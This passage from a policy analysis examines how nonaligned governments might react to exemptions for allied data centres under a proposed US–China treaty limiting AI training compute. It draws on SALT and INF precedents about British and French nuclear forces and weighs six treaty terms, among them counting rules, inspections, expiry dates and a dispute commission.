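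Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, notes that India, Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and the whole EU stayed out of WAICO. Hárs was surprised that only ten of Africa's 55 states had signed, though later signatures raise that to 13. Hárs thinks Ethiopia and Kenya joined because they owed China for large infrastructure projects, but gives no evidence beyond the debts. If Hárs is right, some governments might support China in a dispute over AI limits for reasons unrelated to fairness.

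In May, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. The 37 signatures since then weaken that claim, but joining WAICO commits a government to very little. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Forum Macao also lists reducing inequalities in access to AI as an aim. None of this obliges Brazil or Indonesia to defend China if it stops observing a separate agreement on AI limits.

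The 35 countries that signed the American statement endorsed a "pro-growth and pro-innovation" approach to regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). WAICO's members want wider access to AI. An agreement like Scher and colleagues' would therefore require governments in both camps to accept less AI than they have asked for.

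### American pressure to choose

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. It was the only country known to belong to both, and its decision alarmed Washington, partly because it has large reserves of minerals needed to make advanced chips.

Stanciuc's *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement to pick a side. The letter did not name China, but warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. Pax Silica is not binding, so the United States would have to rely on persuasion or withholding benefits.

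The pressure on Kazakhstan continued into September, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. It does not seem to have worked quickly. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. In November, Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) still treated both partnerships as current.

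The United States and its closest allies have also considered sorting countries by trust. At their June 2026 summit in France, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which cut off every foreign user. As the summit ended, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join China's planned organisation.

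Nonaligned states would think worse of an exemption from AI limits if Washington used it in the same way. If only Pax Silica members could qualify, and only after leaving WAICO, Kazakhstan could reasonably conclude that the exemption was a reward for taking sides. China's complaints about American blocs would also become more convincing.

### What these governments want

Nonaligned governments have complained for years about unequal access to technology. In 2023 the Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in developing countries, where computing power and skilled people are scarcest. That July BRICS, whose members include Brazil, India, Indonesia, South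 Africa and the UAE as well as China, declared that AI governance should address the needs of all countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the 2026 conference in Shanghai that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

China could cite any of these statements against an allied exemption. But the states behind them mostly want to build and use more AI themselves, so they could cite the same statements against the limits. On the assumptions used earlier for the Gulf data centres, a cluster of 1,000 Blackwell chips would reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days. A Brazilian or Indonesian laboratory could therefore reach the limit with a modest national cluster. Even a run a hundredth of that size would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

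American and Chinese companies own most of the large existing models that the draft would allow to stay in use. A country that had trained none would be in much the same position as India, which tested its bomb too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Governments in Nairobi or Jakarta might therefore see China as one of the privileged states.

The Gulf states have the opposite interest, because they would host the exempt data centres. The UAE accepted special access to American chips in July 2026 despite belonging to BRICS, and it would be unlikely to call a similar privilege unfair under AI limits. Saudi Arabia might complain if the exemption covered only the UAE, since its AI company Humain still needs American licences for its chips. An exemption for Saudi Arabia could settle that complaint, but it would make China's position worse.

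India's position is the hardest to predict. It denounced the NPT for decades as discriminatory, then accepted an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules in 2008 without joining the treaty. It now belongs to Pax Silica but not to WAICO, and Hárs attributes its absence from WAICO partly to Pakistan's membership. If Washington exempted the Gulf states but not India, New Delhi would probably object strongly. It would most likely demand to join the exempt group, as it in effect managed to do in nuclear trade, and it would not want to appear to side with Beijing.

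### The same exemption in two versions

Suppose the agreement let certain countries put 35,000 Blackwell chips in one data centre and train models there above the general limit, with American and Chinese inspectors always on site. With the same number of chips and the same inspections, this exemption could be open to any state that accepted the inspectors, including China, or reserved for countries that Washington named as partners.

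No government has taken a position on either version. The judgments below are inferences from each country's interests, memberships and past conduct.

| Government | China's complaint if the exemption is open | China's complaint if it is reserved for US partners |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Qatar | Reject | Reject, or stay silent |
| India | Reject | Reject if India qualifies; otherwise demand to be included |
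| Kazakhstan | Reject | Sympathise, but avoid taking sides in public |
| Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | Mostly reject, if they can obtain chips | Accept, without necessarily accepting defection |
| Pakistan | Probably reject, if China can supply it | Accept, especially if India qualifies |
| Iran | Possibly accept, since it would not want American inspectors | Accept |
| Kenya and Ethiopia | Show little interest, or object to the limits | Accept, but object to the limits as well |

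China would have a weak complaint against the open version because it could use the exemption itself, but many other states could not afford to. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, 35,000 chips would cost $1.1 billion, not counting the building or the 100 megawatts of power, so the right to build such a site might be worth nothing to Ethiopia.

Export controls could cause resentment even among countries that could afford an exempt data centre. Under Washington's November 2026 rule, exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil and Indonesia. If the rule stayed in force, the United States could grant every country the right to an exempt data centre and then refuse to license the chips. Brazil and Indonesia would have good reason to treat this as equivalent to a reserved exemption. For the exemption to be open in practice, countries that accepted inspection would also need a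 reasonable chance of buying the hardware.

The open exemption is fairer, but it could be more dangerous for China. If 20 countries used it, they would have 700,000 chips between them, more than the UAE's preliminary deal would have let it import in a year. A reserved exemption with three sites would involve 105,000. Inspectors would also have to watch 20 sites under the open exemption, and one failure might let an American laboratory complete a forbidden project. Beijing might therefore have a stronger motive to leave under the open exemption but a much weaker justification.

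The reserved version would hurt Washington most in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. All three belong to WAICO, and Brazil and South Africa had already complained at the 2026 NPT conference that the nuclear-armed states were inflexible. They would probably agree that the rule was unfair. But they would not necessarily want China to respond with a frontier training run, because an unrestricted race between the two powers would not give them more access or make them safer.

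China could get more support by demanding a matching exemption for its partners than by exceeding the limits itself. A data centre in Indonesia or Pakistan would give those countries something they want, which a training run in Shanghai would not. China did something similar when it sold reactors to Pakistan after India received its nuclear exemption. Other governments might consider a matching exemption fair even though it would loosen the limits further.

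### Blaming both powers

Nonaligned governments might well decide that Washington and Beijing were both at fault. If the agreement's text contained the exemption, China would have accepted it by signing, and other governments would ask why. They would also remember that the two powers had given only themselves vetoes. The Non-Aligned Movement already demands nuclear disarmament from all five recognised nuclear states, including China.

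China would have a better case if the United States had merely tolerated an ally's violation, because Beijing would not have agreed to it. China would need evidence that other governments could check, such as a report from the agreement's technical body. If China had only its own satellite images and intelligence, a cautious government could say it did not know whom to believe.

Basu writes that developing countries are wary of ideological disputes and willing to work with several powers at once. In a dispute over AI limits, such a government might abstain from any vote condemning China while refusing to endorse its defection. It could also decide that it need not follow rules the two strongest countries did not follow, and start buying chips outside the agreement. That would make the limits harder to restore, even if Washington and Beijing settled their dispute.

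It might be enough for Beijing if nonaligned states took neither side, since it would need them only to keep trading with it and renting it chips, not to praise its decision. A government that blamed both powers would have little reason to enforce American sanctions.

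## Treaty terms that could remove the grievance

Negotiators could settle how to treat allied compute in the text of an AI agreement, before China had a grievance. American and Soviet officials spent almost two decades on a similar problem. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, Britain already had submarines armed with nuclear missiles and France was building some. The Soviet Union wanted to count every weapon that could hit its territory, whoever owned it, but the United States would limit only American and Soviet forces.

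### British and French weapons in the Soviet–American treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972, limiting each side's launchers for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces a statement that the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, had made nine days earlier about NATO's submarines. Semenov said that the United States and its allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers. Of these, 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies went beyond what they already had or were building, he said, the Soviet Union would "have the right to a corresponding increase". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that the United States did not accept this argument. Both men repeated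 their positions on the day of the signing.

A party cannot change a treaty by making a statement that the other party rejects, so Moscow gained no legal right to build more submarines. But it had put its objection on record, which would make it harder for anyone to claim later that Moscow had accepted the allied forces.

The agreement gave the Soviet Union higher ceilings: 62 submarines and 950 launchers, against 44 and 710 for the United States. Schroeder (1987), in *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces*, reports that at least one analyst saw this as tacit compensation for the British and French submarines. Others disagreed. Washington also wanted to halt the growth of the Soviet fleet while the next American missiles were still in development, which gave it another reason to accept the gap. Congress then called for equal limits in future agreements. It would probably object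 just as strongly if China got a higher ceiling in return for ignoring data centres in the Gulf.

At Vladivostok in November 1974, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and dropped the demand about allied forces. President Ford stopped asking for cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles. Soviet officials later described those missiles as their compensation for the British and French weapons, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said there had been no compensation.

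Moscow also feared that Washington would pass restricted weapons to its allies. In November 1975 the draft of the next treaty, SALT II, contained two Soviet articles, one forbidding each side to get round the treaty through other states and one forbidding transfers of strategic weapons, including components and blueprints, to any other state. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, proposed deleting both. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*, the allies worried in December 1977 that the treaty would stop them from getting American cruise missile technology.

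SALT II, signed in June 1979, kept only the general article, known as a non-circumvention clause. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side promises "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty, through any other state". *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025) describes how the clause did not stop Britain from choosing the American Trident missile a year later. By Schroeder's figures, the new submarines would raise Britain's strategic warheads from 128 to 512. This is an imperfect test of the clause because the United States never ratified SALT II, although it and the Soviet Union broadly observed the treaty.

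An AI agreement would need more specific wording. It could forbid members from moving oversized training runs to another country, or from sending staff, algorithms or model files to support such runs there. The United States would then clearly breach the agreement if it helped a laboratory in a non-member state with such a run, even if that state had promised nothing.

The Soviet Union renewed its demand in the early 1980s, in talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in Europe. According to Schroeder, Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered in December 1982 to cut Soviet medium-range missiles west of the Urals to 162, the number Moscow counted for Britain and France together. Mikhail Gorbachev set the demand aside at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, according to Zubenko. After the summit failed, Soviet spokesmen said a separate agreement on these missiles would revive the demand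 (*Reykjavik and European Security* gives their conditions). Gorbachev finally dropped it on 28 February 1987.

The INF Treaty followed that December. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, recounts that President Reagan described it as eliminating "an entire class" of American and Soviet missiles. The treaty did not cover British and French missiles. Its verification provisions were also groundbreaking, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The treaty lasted until August 2019, after the United States had announced its withdrawal.

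### Why Moscow signed without getting its way

Moscow valued what these treaties offered more than it minded the exception for allied forces. The INF Treaty removed an American force planned at 572 warheads, some of them on fast ballistic missiles close to Soviet territory. Refusing to sign would have left those weapons in place without limiting the British and French ones. The allied arsenals were also small. Zubenko, writing for a Moscow think tank, concludes that they were too limited to alter the strategic balance and that Soviet diplomats often used them for leverage without expecting to limit them. The diplomats also took the allied weapons into account when deciding what ceilings to accept on Soviet forces.

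Moscow set the complaint aside in 1987 but could still use it as a justification decades later. Russia raised it again after 2018, and once more when it suspended New START in 2023.

China might do the same. If an agreement held back American laboratories, China could sign it even if it didn't count allied compute, record its objection, and raise the issue again when relations soured. American negotiators should therefore not assume that China would refuse to sign unless its demand about the Gulf were met, or that it had dropped the demand if it signed.

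The comparison with British and French submarines understates the risk in some respects, because Beijing would have less reason than Moscow to wait. Submarines take years to build, so Moscow had plenty of warning when allied fleets grew, whereas a data centre can be built in months. Britain and France also controlled their own weapons and fiercely defended that independence, but American companies would run many of the exempt chips in the Gulf. Exempt compute could also become a large share of the compute that matters, since the limits would restrict everyone else.

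### Six terms and the grounds they affect

Six terms in an AI agreement could reduce the problem. None of them deals with all three grounds, and one makes the security problem worse.

| Term | Legal ground | Security motive | Public justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge chips to the state whose companies control them | Weakens | Little effect alone | Weakens |
| Make hosts join before they receive chips | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
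| Allow exemptions only at inspected sites | Little effect | Weakens most | Weakens slightly |
| Give China's partners equal entitlements | Removes | Strengthens | Largely removes |
| Set expiry dates for exemptions | Little effect before expiry | Weakens | Weakens slightly |
| Send disputes to a commission before any suspension | Delays | Little effect without a freeze | Weakens if China skips this step |

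### Charging chips to whoever controls them

A counting rule determines which state is responsible for a chip. Suppose a Gulf campus has 100,000 Blackwell chips, half run by American firms and half by a local company. A territorial rule would assign all of them to the host country, while a control rule would assign each chip to the country whose company decides what it runs. The result also depends on whether the host has joined the agreement, because a non-member has no obligations under it.

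| Counting rule | Host | Charged to the United States | Charged to the host | Charged to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Member | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Territorial | Non-member | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Control | Member | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Control | Non-member | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Scher and colleagues' draft has no national quotas, so a state held responsible for chips would have to declare them, open them to inspectors and answer for their use. In an agreement with quotas, the chips would also count against that state's quota. Suppose the host were a member with a quota of 60,000 chips. The territorial rule would assign it 100,000 chips, which is 40,000 over its quota. The control rule would assign it 50,000, which is 10,000 under, and assign the other 50,000 to the United States. If the United States had already filled its own quota, it would have to give up 50,000 chips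 elsewhere.

The control rule would settle the argument about what "jurisdiction" means. As long as Washington declared the American half, China could not claim, in a legal dispute or in public, that the United States was hiding compute abroad. The security problem would remain, because if the host stayed out of the treaty, the 50,000 chips not counted against any country could perform 10^26 operations in about 26 days, on the assumptions used earlier. Even the chips counted against the United States would worry Beijing unless someone checked how they were being used.

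If a treaty counted compute against the home country of the company running it, the United States would no longer benefit from putting American compute offshore. A host country with a quota would benefit, since American tenants would no longer use it up. China would have to answer for servers that its own companies run in Malaysia, which may make it hesitate to ask for the rule.

The main weakness is the definition of control, because one company can own the chips, another can operate them and a third can rent them. If the rule followed ownership, an American firm could sell its 50,000 chips to a Gulf investor, rent them back and reduce the American charge to zero without changing how the chips were used. A company's nationality can also change, and Washington wants G42 to become an American company. If G42 ran the local half of the campus and became American, the American charge would double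 to 100,000 chips even though no chips had moved.

Assigning computing power to the country that uses it would be more accurate. If an American laboratory rented the local half for a month, the United States would be responsible for that half during the month. This requires reliable records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors check it, for example by running part of the work again. The rerun would have to be done in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to arrange.

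### Making hosts join before they receive chips

If the Gulf host had to join first, the bottom row of the table would disappear, because every chip on the campus would be charged to a member. The host would also come under the training limit and have to admit inspectors. This would weaken China's security motive for defecting, its complaint about privileged outsiders, and its legal grounds, since American firms could lawfully supply a member. If the host later broke the limits, China would at least have a clear breach to cite.

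Scher and colleagues see access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason for countries to join. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping chips in fewer countries also makes monitoring easier, because fewer governments have to cooperate for it to succeed.

Washington would find it harder to use chips as a quick reward for military help, as it did with the UAE. China would face the same restriction with Pakistan if Pakistan stayed out of the agreement. Host states would have to obey rules that the United States and China had largely written for themselves, and they might refuse. France refused to let the superpowers discuss its nuclear forces without it, and Gorbachev conceded in 1985 that this "stands to reason". The UAE could reasonably demand a say in the agreement as a condition of joining. Each new veto would slow decisions, which neither Washington nor Beijing would welcome.

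Suppliers can also waive such a condition for a country they want to court, as they did for India's nuclear trade. The rule would also come too late for chips already in the Gulf when the agreement took effect. Negotiators could address this by barring suppliers from providing spare parts, new chips or software support to any host that did not join within, say, a year. The older chips would keep working for some time but lose value as newer ones appeared.

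### Allowing exemptions only at inspected sites

Inspection addresses the security motive most directly, because it lowers the chance that a forbidden project succeeds unnoticed. Inspectors could immediately count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart think that in under two years engineers could design and test a secure processor to help with this, and then add it to existing chips.

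One promising method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. Training across a whole data centre requires its chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. A campus of 100,000 chips would have about 780 such groups. A single group of Blackwell chips would need about 100 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than 27 years to reach 10^26. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but not to any code, which should make the method more acceptable to American companies.

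Requiring slow connections would suit an exemption for serving customers. If the exemption allowed large training runs, slow connections would defeat its purpose, and inspectors would have to examine the training itself. American laboratories would risk revealing their methods to Chinese inspectors. The UAE's armed forces, who are among Washington's approved chip buyers, would also have secrets to protect. China would have to expect similar demands for inspection at any exempt site its companies used.

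Inspection does little about unfairness, since a Chinese company could still object that Shanghai had no exemption like the Gulf's. It could also fail technically if a hostile operator combined an exempt site with many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that even centres with 5,000 chips could contribute to one large run. War could also interrupt inspection, especially in the Gulf. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after its nuclear sites were bombed, and if missiles forced inspectors out of Abu Dhabi, the chips there might keep running without them. The agreement could reduce this risk by automatically suspending the exemption whenever inspectors had to leave, so that China would not have to respond by suspending the limits.

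### Giving China's partners equal entitlements

The treaty could let the United States and China each name three partners, with each partner allowed to host 100,000 exempt chips. This would answer the complaint of unfairness better than any other term. China would also have no legal ground to object to exempt sites that stayed within the agreed numbers, because it would have accepted those numbers and received the same right.

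But the exempt total would rise from 300,000 chips to 600,000. All the chips China had feared would still be exempt, and Washington would have to worry about Chinese laboratories training models in Pakistan. Each side might conclude that the other was about to escape the limits. The Gulf states would lose some of the advantage of being exempt but would probably prefer that to having no exemption.

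In May 1983 Andropov proposed a more dangerous version of this idea when he offered to match the number of British and French warheads, not just their missiles. If Washington had agreed, Britain's planned increase from 128 to 512 warheads would have entitled the Soviet Union to 384 more. Similarly, if an AI treaty automatically raised the limits for China's partners whenever it raised those for American partners, both groups could keep expanding without violating it. A fixed total for each side would prevent this.

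Equal numbers might not mean equal compute either. Huawei's chips are slower, so 100,000 of them would do much less work than 100,000 Blackwells. Negotiators could set the entitlement in operations per second, but China's partners would then need more chips and electricity to use it fully, and Beijing might prefer to keep scarce chips at home. If Washington refused to license better chips for Pakistan or Indonesia, Chinese officials could say the equality was only nominal, and the complaint about exclusive clubs would return.

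### Setting expiry dates

Better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous every year. An exemption that ended after two years would let China refuse renewal before the risk grew much further. The allowance could also shrink each year. To keep the threat constant at the low estimate of algorithmic progress, the allowance would have to fall from 100,000 chips to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. At the high estimate, it would have to fall below 1,700 by the end of the first year.

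An expiry date gives Beijing a lawful alternative to suspending the whole agreement, and it keeps a temporary exemption from becoming accepted merely because years pass without objection. It does not make the exemption fairer while it lasts. Washington already uses expiry dates with partners, as it did for G42's approval to import chips.

If exemptions expired unless renewed, Gulf investors would pay most of the cost. They would hesitate to finance a data center campus that might lose much of its value in two years, and would press Washington to promise renewal in advance. Beijing could use each renewal to demand concessions on other issues, perhaps Taiwan or chip exports. The agreement could make that harder by specifying what inspectors must confirm before an exemption is renewed.

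A deadline can also arrive before a replacement is ready. The 1972 agreement expired in October 1977, 20 months before Brezhnev and President Carter signed SALT II. Nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for the two governments to manage the gap. An AI treaty would be safer if only the exemption expired and the general limits stayed in force until the parties agreed to change them.

### Sending disputes to a standing commission

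The SALT agreements created a Standing Consultative Commission where American and Soviet officials could raise complaints. Its tasks under SALT II included discussing ambiguous situations, exchanging information voluntarily and considering changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. The two sides also had to use the commission to notify each other, at least twice a year, about weapons they had dismantled or replaced. The commission could not impose a decision on either side.

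An AI agreement could require China to take a complaint about allied compute to a body like the SALT commission before suspending any of its obligations. This would delay China's use of a legal ground for suspension, and other governments would be less likely to accept its explanation if it ignored the procedure. The procedure would help most with honest disagreements, such as which country should answer for chips that an American company had rented out. But the SALT commission could not settle every dispute. The Federation of American Scientists records that President Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that Moscow had broken its commitment to observe SALT II.

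Delay is riskier with AI than it was with missiles. If the commission had 60 days to consider a complaint, the Gulf campus could meanwhile perform about 4.7 × 10^26 operations, more than Nesov's estimate for Claude Fable 5. Beijing would have good reason to reject a procedure that let the disputed training run finish before the commission ruled. The agreement could instead freeze training at the site until the ruling and let the chips continue to serve customers. Slow connections between groups of chips would help enforce the freeze.

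The American companies and the host would bear the cost of each freeze, and China might file weak complaints just to interrupt their work. Limiting how many freezes each government could request in a year would discourage this. Deadlock is harder to prevent, because a commission with only American and Chinese members could split evenly on every important case. The treaty could at least let the commission's technical staff publish their findings, such as the number of chips and the size of the largest training run, without either government's consent. Washington would have to accept that such a report might justify a Chinese suspension, and Beijing would have to accept that inspectors might publish the same facts about a site in Shenzhen.
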